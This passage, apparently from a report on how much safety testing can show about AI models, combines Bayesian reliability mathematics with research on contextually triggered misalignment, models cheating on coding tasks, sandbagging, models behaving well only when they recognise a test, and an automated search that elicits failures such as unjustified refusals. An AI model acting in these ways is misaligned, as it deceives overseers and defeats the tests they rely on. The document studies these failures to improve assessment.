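But ordinary training can produce flaws that show up only in particular contexts. Researchers discovered in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with undisclosed security holes, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect they call emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested some common remedies and found that these often confined the misbehaviour to certain contexts without removing it.

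In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The fish recipes, 20% of the total, all contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal. The researchers then asked eight open-ended questions 100 times each, in an ordinary version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea. The ordinary versions produced no misaligned answers. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. When the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% were.

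The table shows this result and those of several other experiments.

| Training | Cue added to the test | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% normal recipes (GPT-4o) | A fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat (GPT-4o) | A request to format the answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
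| The same mixture (GPT-4.1) | The same request | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats (GPT-4o) | The same request | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | A statement that the answer is for a class | Near zero | 7.1% |

The effect isn't universal. GPT-4o trained on the teaching examples gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the classroom cue. The 0.41% in the fourth row is about ten answers out of 2,400, so the exact rate is uncertain.

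The cues can also be hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that made it take on the persona of Adolf Hitler whenever a question used a particular format. During training they added an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, to see whether this would keep the persona out of other contexts. It mostly did when the test left out the instruction, but when the test included it, the model called itself Hitler almost every time. The model also often did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters. When told to be funny, some versions never called themselves Hitler and others did up to 90% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues conclude that a tester who doesn't know what the bad training data looked like is unlikely to guess such cues.

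Researchers deliberately used bad data in these small experiments. Dubiński and colleagues also cite a more realistic study by Anthropic, in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks and began to misbehave more widely. Safety training then removed the misbehaviour in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model worked as an agent.

Milder flaws of this type also occur in commercial models. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 said no, then gave 13 as the correct answer. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) attribute such failures to accidental patterns in training data, such as a style of question that usually comes with a false claim. They couldn't check this for commercial models, whose data are private, but they traced similar failures in the open model Tülu 3 to its published training data.

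Like Srivastava's worst case, a real model can therefore look almost perfect until the right cue appears. But the known cues are subjects, formats and phrases, and similar cues often work too, so they are much easier to find than triggers scattered at random.

### Ordinary users

According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), safety evidence has to cover failures that adversarial users, changes in the inputs or the system itself may cause. Testers need different evidence for each.

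Ordinary users aren't trying to make the model fail, so the earlier formulas apply as long as the test inputs match real use. If a ferry company used the model trained on poisonous fish recipes for customer service, nearly every query would mention the sea. Tests drawn from the general public's questions would then badly understate its failure rate.

The ferry company therefore needs tests drawn from its own customers' questions. Information about the training data would also help, because testers could design questions around its peculiarities. If they knew that all the poisonous recipes in the data contained fish, they could ask about fish in many unrelated settings.

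A failure that is rare for each user can still affect many people. Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the fish experiment, told Qureshi (2026) that a 1-in-1,000 chance of seriously misaligned behaviour could be very harmful if a billion people use a chatbot every month. If each user faces that chance in a month, the behaviour would affect about a million people.

### Users who search for failures

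An attacker who finds one input that triggers the flaw can use it against every copy, and so can anyone the attacker gives it to. The failure rate on ordinary queries then matters much less than whether such an input exists and how hard it is to find.

Suppose 1 in 10 million of the prompts that attackers might try gets past a model's safeguards. A developer who tries 100,000 such prompts has a 1% chance of finding one that works. If 1,000 attackers try 100,000 each, the chance that at least one succeeds is

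1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^100,000,000 = 99.995%.

The prompt doesn't even have to work every time, because attackers can keep resending it.

Attackers also don't have to search at random. Murray and colleagues built an automated search that starts from a description of a failure, such as refusing a harmless request. It works in rounds:

1. Pick up to five features of a prompt, such as its language, subject or tone, and have a model write a prompt that combines them.
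2. Send about 360 such prompts to the target model, and have a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails.
3. Keep the worst failures found so far, and choose their features more often in the next round.

With the typical settings of 20 rounds and 15 parallel searches, this takes about 108,000 prompts. Murray and colleagues then checked the top 75 results for each model and type of failure. For unjustified refusals, 100% of these results were genuine failures for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 13% for Gemini 3, and 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. These percentages measure how well the search worked, not how often users would see such refusals.

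The failures were also easy to reproduce with different wording. In nine of the experiments, Murray and colleagues reworded each of the top 45 prompts in 20 ways and ran every version 100 times. In most of these experiments, the average failure rate was in the tens of percent, only slightly lower than with the original wording. Blocking only the exact prompts would therefore leave most of the problem in place.

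A random sample with no failures is weak evidence that a model is safe against an attacker who searches for flaws. A developer needs evidence from testers who searched at least as hard as attackers would, with a record of the testers' skills, tools, access and time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for not justifying its claim to test thoroughly enough, even though it acknowledges that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than its own testers do.

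Even a long search can miss an input that triggers the flaw, so the developer also needs safeguards that work when the model fails, such as the hospital's program that blocks excessive doses.

### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the trigger for its bad behaviour is the lack of any sign of testing. That trigger can be very rare in the tests but present in nearly all real use.

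Suppose a model recognises a share r of the tests and never fails on those. Its probability of failing a test is then (1 − r) × p instead of p. The table shows the effect over 10,000 tests for a model that fails on 1 in 1,000 real queries.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.995% |
| 90% | 63% |
| 99% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 0% |

If a model recognises 99% of the tests and hides its flaw in those, running ten times as many tests would raise the chance of detection from 9.5% to 63%. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help if it recognised and hid the flaw in all of them. GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all the traditional tests in OpenAI's study, although recognising a test doesn't mean that a model behaves differently in it.

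*The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem for eval realism* argues that alignment tests are reassuring only to the extent that the model can't reliably tell them from deployment. This is hardest for the most serious failures, because nobody can safely give a model a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe. The test therefore has to differ from reality in some way that the model might notice.

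A similar problem arises when a model deliberately hides an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) starts from the fact that a model that can't tell two inputs apart has to answer both the same way, so a tester who can tell them apart and tries both will notice. But a model that can tell them apart can still answer as if it couldn't. Tests can therefore show that a model draws a distinction, but can't show that it doesn't unless the model cooperates. No test of a model's answers will reveal the hidden ability if the model imitates a weaker one exactly.

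The theory assumes that the model knows what the tester can perceive and can produce the right imitation, which may be beyond many models. A tester who notices finer differences can detect less exact imitations. Mahran also recommends comparing several sources of evidence, because a model that controls only its written reasoning can't hide what the other sources reveal. One published technique adds random noise to the model's weights, which can disrupt the concealment and reveal the hidden ability.

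The further evidence therefore has to come from the model's internal workings, from monitoring after release, or from tests that the model can't distinguish from real use. Tools for examining a model's internals have limits too. Evans told Qureshi that one such tool, which describes a model's internal activity in words, might detect a malicious trigger while it was active, but he was less optimistic that it could discover an inactive one. Srivastava's analysis of internal detectors assumes that the detector already recognises trigger inputs better than chance and that the tester has samples from real use.

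### Gaps in tests for dangerous capabilities

Developers also test whether models have dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks. Gaps in these tests can delay or prevent a warning. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents an early mathematical model of the problem. It puts danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and estimates an AI model's danger as the highest level the tests detect.

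Each part of the scale has a detection rate, which is higher where the tests are better. If a model's true level is y, the chance that the tests fail to show that it has passed a threshold y* is

exp(−total detection rate between y* and y).

Suppose the threshold is 5 and the detection rate is 0.5 per unit up to level 6, but only 0.1 above that because nobody has built good tests for more severe dangers. By the time models reach level 10, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing is

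exp(−(1 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.1)) = exp(−0.9) = 41%.

The table compares this with other cases. Its rates reproduce the results that Bova and colleagues report.

| Where the tests work well | Threshold | Chance of missing the crossing, rate 0.5 | Chance of missing the crossing, rate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole scale | 5 | 8% | 0.005% |
| Only up to level 6 | 5 | 41% | 9% |
| Only up to level 6 | 8 | 82% | 82% |

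In the last row, better tests at low levels make no difference because none of them apply above the threshold.

Late warnings are also a problem. If danger rises by one unit per time step and the tests cover the whole scale, the average delay is 0.5 steps at the higher rate and 1.5 at the lower one. With the gap above level 6, the tests are worse, but the average delay at the lower rate falls to 1.27 steps because it leaves out crossings that the tests never detect, which are now much more common.

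Developers can allow for delays by setting an alarm below the level they consider dangerous. Google DeepMind calls these alarms "alert thresholds" and intends them to go off before a model could reach a dangerous level between assessments. In Bova and colleagues' model, a 95% chance of a warning in time requires a margin of about 3 divided by the detection rate. The margin is 1.5 units at a rate of 2 and 6 units at a rate of 0.5. If the dangerous level is 5, a 6-unit margin is impossible because the alarm would have to be set below zero.

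The numbers are only illustrative, and Bova and colleagues assume that danger can be measured on a single scale and that tests never raise false alarms. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises of safety arguments that use such tests. The first is that a model that doesn't show a capability in tests probably can't use it to cause harm, and the second is that testers will see warning signs before a dangerous capability arrives.

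Later work gives reasons to doubt the premise about undetected capabilities. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the AI testing organisation Apollo Research has observed that models often fail a task without tools but succeed with better prompting and software. The paper argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about a particular test set-up unless it includes how hard the testers tried. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders have reportedly used such software to reveal greater cyber capabilities than developers measured before release.

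A test can also be thorough but measure the wrong capability. Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because it did badly on tests of stealth and of awareness of its situation. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers pointed out that severe harm doesn't always require stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, though nobody had hidden anything. A model with access to a similar system might do comparable damage even if it scored badly on stealth.

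The reviewers also objected that the argument had no expiry date, even though it depends on models lacking certain abilities, many of which developers are actively trying to improve. They recommended that such arguments state what evidence would make them invalid. Even a small update to a model may be enough to invalidate one. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* presents a proof that tests of a model's answers can't guarantee how it will behave after further training, because two models can answer every question identically and still change in different ways when a developer trains them on the same new data.

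## Combining clean tests with earlier evidence

Before testing a model, developers usually know how earlier versions behaved, what the training data contained and which repairs worked. This knowledge matters because a clean test result supports only modest claims by itself. Bayesian statistics gives rules for combining the two.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how modest. They imagined an assessor with no idea of a system's failure rate, and represented this ignorance with a flat prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible. They counted hours of running, but the argument works the same way for queries:

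1. If the failure probability is p, the chance of n clean tests is about e^(−np).
2. With a flat prior, the assessor's updated belief about p is proportional to that chance, which gives the density n · e^(−np).
3. The chance that the next m queries are also clean is e^(−mp), averaged over that belief:

∫ e^(−mp) · n · e^(−np) dp = n / (n + m).

When the number of future queries, m, equals the number of clean tests, n, the chance of no failures is one half. After 10,000 clean tests, the assessor has only an even chance of seeing no failures in the next 10,000 queries, and a 0.1% chance of seeing none in a day of 10 million queries.

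Littlewood and Strigini admit that a flat prior is unrealistic, so they also asked what an assessor would need to believe beforehand to reach a strong conclusion. In one of their examples, the system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and it has passed a 1,000-hour test. The assessor had to start with a 45.8% belief that the system would last a million hours, and the clean test raised this to 50%, so nearly all the final confidence came from the prior belief.

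### Believing that one flaw is absent

A developer can get more out of a clean result by asking about one flaw at a time. Let π be the belief, before testing, that a particular flaw is absent, and let p now be the failure probability the flaw would cause if it were present. A model without the flaw is certain to pass n tests for it, and a model with the flaw passes them all with probability (1 − p)^n. By Bayes' rule, the belief that the flaw is absent after n clean tests is

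π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − p)^n).

The table starts from π = 50%.

| How often the flaw would show | After 10,000 clean tests | After 150,000 | After 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 queries | 73% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 55% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 50.2% | 54% | 73% |

If a flaw makes a model fail a test with probability p, then n tests without a failure multiply the odds that the flaw is absent by about e^(np), where np is the number of failures expected if the flaw is present. When np is 1, the odds become 2.7 times as high. When np is 0.01, as it is for the rarest flaw after 10,000 tests, the odds rise by 1%.

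"Free of this flaw" is a more usable claim for a language model than "free of flaws". Nobody could defend the claim that a language model has no flaws, though it may be plausible for a very simple program. If π is zero, the formula gives zero after any number of clean tests.

The narrower claim also lets the tester choose inputs on which the flaw would show often. For example, the medical chatbot may get 1 in 20 microgram questions wrong, but only 1 in 1,000 of the hospital's queries mentions micrograms. If the tester starts out 50% confident that this flaw is absent, 10,000 clean queries drawn from the hospital's traffic raise that confidence to 62%, while 100 clean microgram questions raise it to 99.4%.

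That result depends on the flaw causing an error on 1 in 20 microgram questions. If it caused an error on only 1 in 1,000, the same 100 questions would raise the belief to just 52.5%. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that testers usually can't establish a minimum for p, because it is hard to show by experiment that a very rare event is impossible.

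### Where a starting belief could come from

A developer's own record is one possible source of earlier evidence. Littlewood and Strigini use a standard rule for someone who starts out ignorant: after n successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this rule, if eight earlier models from the same training process were free of the flaw, the ninth has a 9/10 chance of being free of it. Littlewood and Strigini think such figures are probably optimistic, because a new product may differ from the old ones in a way that matters.

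A developer can also use a check with a known miss rate. Suppose 1 in 5 comparable models has had the flaw, and an audit catches it in four out of five models where researchers planted it. The belief that a model is free of the flaw after it passes the audit is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 95%.

Strigini and Povyakalo discuss a weakness in both methods, which is that nobody knows for certain that the earlier products were free of the flaw, only that they ran for a long time without showing it. The proposed solution is to treat the failure rate of such products as close to zero instead of exactly zero, which makes little difference over a limited period of use.

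Expert intuition is a poor substitute for records. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people known to judge probabilities well, such as weather forecasters and bookmakers, make predictions every day and soon learn whether they were right. But an expert in critical software sees few products and rarely learns their true failure rates.

Good engineering practice is relevant evidence, but people often use it to support the wrong claim. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini argue that careful development and proof make it more likely that a program has no faults, but don't show that its failure rate is below a particular number. They also complain that engineers still weren't recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

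### Using the least favourable prior

A tester with a good value for π still has to choose p. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, avoids that choice. The tester states only the beliefs they can defend, considers every prior distribution consistent with those beliefs, and reports the least favourable result.

Strigini and Povyakalo worked out the case in which the assessor has to justify only one number, the probability that the flaw is absent. Suppose that probability is 50% and the model has passed n tests. How likely is the model to get through the next n queries without the flaw causing a failure?

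A flaw that showed very often would almost certainly have appeared in the tests, and one that showed very rarely would probably stay hidden in the next n queries too. The worst value of p is somewhere in between. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that the least favourable prior puts the whole of the other 50% on that one value. If u = (1 − p)^n, the chance of another clean run is

(0.5 + 0.5u²) / (0.5 + 0.5u).

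This has a minimum of 0.83, at u = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414. With 10,000 tests, the worst case is a flaw that shows about once in 11,300 queries. The assessor can therefore claim at least an 83% chance without assuming anything about how often the flaw would show.

The table gives the same calculation for other periods of use, after 10,000 clean tests.

| Queries still to come | Flat prior on the failure rate | At least, with 50% belief that the flaw is absent | At least, with 90% belief |
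|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91% | 97% | 99.6% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 83% | 97% |
| 100,000 | 9% | 60% | 93% |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 50.2% | 90.1% |

The tests barely change the starting belief about how the model will handle a full day's traffic. A clean day in use would change it much more, which is one reason to build confidence during release.

A prior that looks cautious can give a much more optimistic answer. Suppose the assessor spreads the other 50% evenly over every p from 0 to 1, so that a flawed model fails half the time on average. A model that bad would fail almost at once, so 10,000 clean tests make the assessor almost certain that the flaw is absent. The calculated chance of another 10,000 clean queries is then 99.995%, compared with 83% for the least favourable prior.

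A single failure from the flaw reduces the guaranteed chance to zero, because it proves that the flaw is present and the assessor has stated no belief that limits how often the flaw causes failures. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage. When a product thought immune to design faults fails, people normally withdraw it, find the fault and start a new argument for the repaired version.

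### Beliefs about several ranges

An assessor who wants to allow for failures has to state more about p. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved the problem for an assessor who gives a probability for each of several ranges of p, but not for individual values within a range.

They compared this conservative assessor with one who uses a uniform prior. To reach a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands without failure, the assessor with the uniform prior needs 4,602 clean demands. The conservative assessor needs 46,861, because it accepts the uniform prior's probabilities for three ranges of failure probability (up to 1 in a million, from there to 1 in 10,000, and above that) but assumes nothing else about the prior. So most of the apparent strength of the shorter test came from details of the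 prior that an assessor might be unable to defend.

If one demand fails, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. With some other choices of range, no number of clean demands makes up for one failure. Suppose the middle range extends up to 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. After a failure, the least favourable assumption for the lowest range is that p was exactly zero, which the failure has ruled out, and for the middle range it is that p is 1 in 1,000. The assessor therefore can't claim that p is below 1 in 1,000, however many clean demands follow, but a 99% chance of 46 clean demands requires p to be no higher than about 1 in 4,600.

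### When more clean tests lower confidence

The calculations so far treat the tests as independent. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) studied what happens if the assessor has some doubt about this independence. Tests are positively correlated if one pass makes the next more likely, perhaps because a batch of inputs was easy or because the grader misses a whole class of failures.

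Suppose an assessor is 75% confident that p is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants to show that p is below 1 in 10,000. The table applies Salako and Zhao's method to this case. In the last column, the assessor is instead 75% confident that p is exactly zero.

| Clean tests | Tests certainly independent | 1% chance that tests are correlated | Same 1% chance, but p may be zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
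| 10,000 | 88% | 87% | 88% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 96.5% | 98.7% |
| 500,000 | almost 100% | 34% | 98.7% |
| 1 million | almost 100% | 0.3% | 98.7% |

In the middle column, confidence rises at first and then collapses, although no test ever fails. The least favourable explanation for a long clean run is that p is just above 1 in 10,000 and the tests are perfectly correlated, so the first pass guaranteed all the others. A million passes are then as likely as one. If p were instead 1 in 100,000 and the tests were independent, a million passes in a row would happen only about once in 22,000 attempts. A longer run is therefore stronger evidence for the correlated explanation, with its higher p.

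The collapse doesn't happen if p may be zero, because a model without the flaw also passes every test. This is another reason to argue that a specific flaw is absent rather than rare.

A few failures can also help, because a mixture of passes and failures rules out perfect correlation. Confidence can then climb towards 100%, though this takes many more tests. A tester who plants failures and confirms that the grader catches them gets some of the same benefit without waiting for the model to fail.

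Very small doubts about whether tests are independent can greatly change the result. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, an assessor who was sure that 100,000 clean tests were independent could be 99% confident that p was below 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor thought there was a 0.35% chance that the tests were positively correlated, the limit rose to 1 in 10. Salako and Zhao had also found in an earlier paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), that assuming independence can make claims extremely optimistic.

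Cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but as tests get longer, doubts about the test software and the grader start to limit the conclusion more than the number of tests does. Littlewood and Strigini's retrospective anticipated this practical problem.

### Records that omit the type of failure

Poor records can also make a cautious calculation too optimistic. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) considered a safety monitor in a driverless car. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, and some records count failures without distinguishing between these two types.

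Knowing the type of mistake makes no difference until the monitor makes one. Suppose it makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. To get back to 95% confidence, an assessor who knows the type of mistake needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions, while one who doesn't know needs about 10 billion.

Recording the type of mistake raises the requirement because a sceptic can use it as evidence against the monitor. If the mistake was a false alarm, the sceptic can suppose that a good monitor would almost never raise one, so this monitor is probably bad. The sceptic can't argue this if the mistake is recorded only as a "failure". If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor would never make one of the two types of mistake, no number of correct decisions is enough.

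Salako and Muhammad's remedy is to repeat the calculation for every possible mix of failure types and use the lowest confidence. For the medical chatbot, it would be easier to record from the start whether each failure was a wrong dose or a needless refusal.

### Doubt about the argument itself

Every calculation in this section could rest on a mistake, such as test inputs that don't match real use. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as systems that passed thorough safety assessments that turned out to be badly wrong. They suggest putting the doubt into the sum. If the assessor believes with probability P that the failure rate is at most q_low, and otherwise trusts only that it is at most q_high, the average rate is at most

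P × q_low + (1 − P) × q_high.

Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a model fails at most once in 10 million queries, and thinks that if the argument is wrong the rate could be 1 in 100. Then

0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001,

or 1 in 1,000. At 10 million queries a day, the developer's claim is one failure a day, but the average is 10,000. Almost all of the average comes from the 10% doubt. Strengthening the claim to 1 in a billion would change nothing noticeable, while raising the confidence from 90% to 99% would cut the average to about 1 in 10,000.

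Clean tests reduce this figure slowly. After 10,000 clean tests, a rate of 1 in 100 is no longer believable, so the worst case becomes a rate of about 1 in 10,000, which the tests could easily have missed. The average is then at most about 1 in 250,000, or 40 failures a day. Bishop and colleagues give a similar example with 80% confidence in a rate of 1 in 100,000, where it takes 1,000 clean demands to bring the average down to 1 in 10,000.

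This works only if the tests are independent of the mistake. If the developer doubts that the grader can recognise the failure, another 10,000 tests with the same grader leave the 10% unchanged.

### Evidence from an earlier version

A new version of a model usually follows one that has answered a great many queries. The IEC 61508 safety standard accepts past use as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think this rule wastes relevant evidence. An assessor may have good reason to believe that the new version is no worse than the old one, for example because engineers only removed known defects or added an independent safety monitor. These reasons are not conclusive, since repairs sometimes introduce new faults.

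Suppose the old version of a model answered 10 million queries without showing a particular flaw that would appear once in 50,000. The old version is then almost certainly free of that flaw. If 1 in 20 past updates introduced a flaw of this kind, the probability that the new version is free of it starts at 95%, and 10,000 clean tests of the new version raise it to 95.9%. Another billion clean queries to the old version wouldn't help, because the remaining doubt is about the update. Updates do introduce such flaws. Calculator hacking, for example, first appeared in GPT-5.1.

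Salako and colleagues found that with conservative inference, too much old evidence can increase the amount of new testing needed. In their example, a driverless car company wants 95% confidence that its car causes a fatal event less than once in 100 million miles. It is 90% confident of having met a target 100 times stricter, and 95% confident that a change made the car no worse. Without any evidence from before the change, it would need about 76 million clean miles. With 460 million clean miles from before the change, their formula requires only about 17 million new ones, but with 10 billion old miles, it requires about 112 million.

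The reversal comes from the 5% doubt about the change. In the worst case this 5% allows, the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is slightly too dangerous. Billions of clean miles make a nearly perfect old version increasingly likely, but they are not evidence against a bad change. A company in this position needs better evidence about the change itself.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

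People who assess whether a whole model is safe combine evidence in much the same way, but usually without formulas. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe. In its August 2026 risk report, which covers the period up to July 15, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

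METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

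A safety case that rests on what a model can't do weakens as models improve, as the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety argument objected. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and that a misaligned model of its ability has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk is 1 in 5,000. If a more capable successor is equally likely to be misaligned but would then have a 1 in 20 chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk rises fifty-fold to 1 in 100, even though the evidence about alignment hasn't changed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after the period the report covers.

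METR also wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk, which limits how much its agreement should change anyone's mind. If a reviewer would agree 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high, someone who was 80% confident that the risk is low should become only 86% confident after the reviewer agrees.

METR's May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from the company's models automating research was very low.

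## Releasing in stages and learning from use

A popular model answers more queries in its first few minutes of use than most developers try before release. *Exposure* is the number of queries that all copies together handle in a period. Because the copies have the same weights, all of it is evidence about the same model. In the running example, 1,000 copies answer 10 million queries a day, so ten copies taking 1% of the traffic answer 200,000 in two days. An engineer who watched only one of the ten would have a 33% chance of seeing the flaw that shows on 1 query in 50,000. Someone who pooled the records of all ten would see four failures on average, and at least one with probability

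1 − 0.99998^200,000 = 98%.

If the developer had moved all 1,000 copies to the new model at once, users would have encountered 400 failures in those two days. *Staged release* avoids this by sending a small share of traffic to the new model and increasing that share as evidence accumulates.

| Share of traffic | Time until a 95% chance of at least one failure | Further failures for each day the developer takes to react |
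|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15 days | 0.2 |
| 1% | 1.5 days | 2 |
| 10% | 3.6 hours | 20 |
| 100% | 22 minutes | 200 |

A small stage helps by limiting how often the model fails while somebody notices the first failure, finds its cause and decides what to do. It doesn't reveal the flaw after fewer failures, because each row needs the same 150,000 queries, which contain three failures on average.

The figures assume that somebody notices every failure and that early users resemble later ones. If the trigger is a tenth as common among early users as among later ones, a two-day stage at 1% has only a 33% chance of revealing the flaw. Choosing early users at random mostly solves this problem, but starting with employees, volunteers or a single country does not. The stage also has to run on every type of server the full release will use, or it can miss a fault that occurs on only some of them.

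### Setting the size of each stage

How fast should a developer widen the release? Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, proposed a rule they call confidence bootstrapping, in which each failure-free period justifies a longer one. If a system has run for T_past without a failure, it may run for a further

T_hor = k × T_past

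before the developer needs to look again. T can be in miles, vehicle-months or queries. The multiplier k depends on how sure the developer was beforehand that the system had no relevant flaw, and on how sure they want to be of getting through the next period without a failure.

The rule uses conservative Bayesian inference, so it holds however often the flaw would show. Let P be the starting belief that the flaw is absent, and u the chance that a model with the flaw would have got through T_past cleanly. The chance of a clean next period is

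(P + (1 − P) × u^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P) × u),

and the developer takes the lowest value this can have for any u. With P = 0.8 and k = 3, the lowest value is about 0.90, at u = 0.6. A developer who is 80% sure that the flaw is absent can therefore run the model for three times as long as its clean record and still have about a 90% chance of no failure. The table gives the starting belief needed for other cases.

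| k | For a 90% chance of no failure | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

In the bottom row, the starting belief is almost as high as the confidence the developer wants, so the clean record adds very little. When the steps are small, most of the confidence comes from the record.

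Bishop and colleagues work through a schedule for driverless cars with k = 3, meaning that each vehicle-month justifies three more as long as nothing has gone wrong. One test car runs for the first month, and three cars run in the second. The total is then four vehicle-months, which would justify 12 cars in the third month, though the schedule uses nine. If nothing has gone wrong by the end of that month, the total is 13 vehicle-months, which justifies another 39, or 4.3 months for the nine cars.

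The developer in the running example can apply the same rule to queries if the 10,000 clean tests came from real use. Suppose the developer is 80% sure that the flaw is absent, and each stage lasts a day.

| Day | Clean queries so far | Queries the rule allows | Share of a day's traffic | Average failures if the flaw is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 0.3% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 120,000 | 1.2% | 2.4 |
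| 3 | 160,000 | 480,000 | 4.8% | 9.6 |
| 4 | 640,000 | 1.92 million | 19% | 38 |
| 5 | 2.56 million | 7.68 million | 77% | 154 |

The rule allows full traffic on the sixth day. If the flaw is present, it has a 95% chance of showing in the first two days. A developer who withdraws the model at the end of the first day on which a failure occurs would expose users to about 2.4 failures on average, compared with 200 on the first day of a full release.

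A more cautious developer who wants a 95% chance of a clean stage, with a starting belief of 82%, has to set k to 1, so each stage can only double the record. Reaching 10 million queries then takes ten stages instead of five.

When use grows, a clean record covers less time. If a factory adds cars to a fleet at a steady rate, total miles grow with the square of time, and the multiplier in calendar time is √(k + 1) − 1 instead of k. With k = 5, a clean year justifies about 1.45 more years. Five clean years therefore justify about 7.2 more, or 5.8 if the factory doubles its output at the end of those five years. The same problem applies to a chatbot that is gaining users quickly.

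The starting belief is the weakest part of the calculation. Bishop and colleagues point out that costly, carefully checked systems have gone into service with serious faults. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. The rule also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, and a single failure reduces the guaranteed confidence to nothing. Bishop and colleagues think the rule suits simple vehicles in controlled places such as mines for their whole lives, but cars on public roads only for an early period. Even an acceptably safe car will have an accident if it drives far enough. A language model will also fail if it is used enough, so the rule is best applied to one serious flaw at a time.

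### What 271 million miles can hide

Driverless cars have the longest public record of learning from use. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they took the human rate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence, the distance without a death is

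ln(20) / (1.09 / 100,000,000) = 275 million miles.

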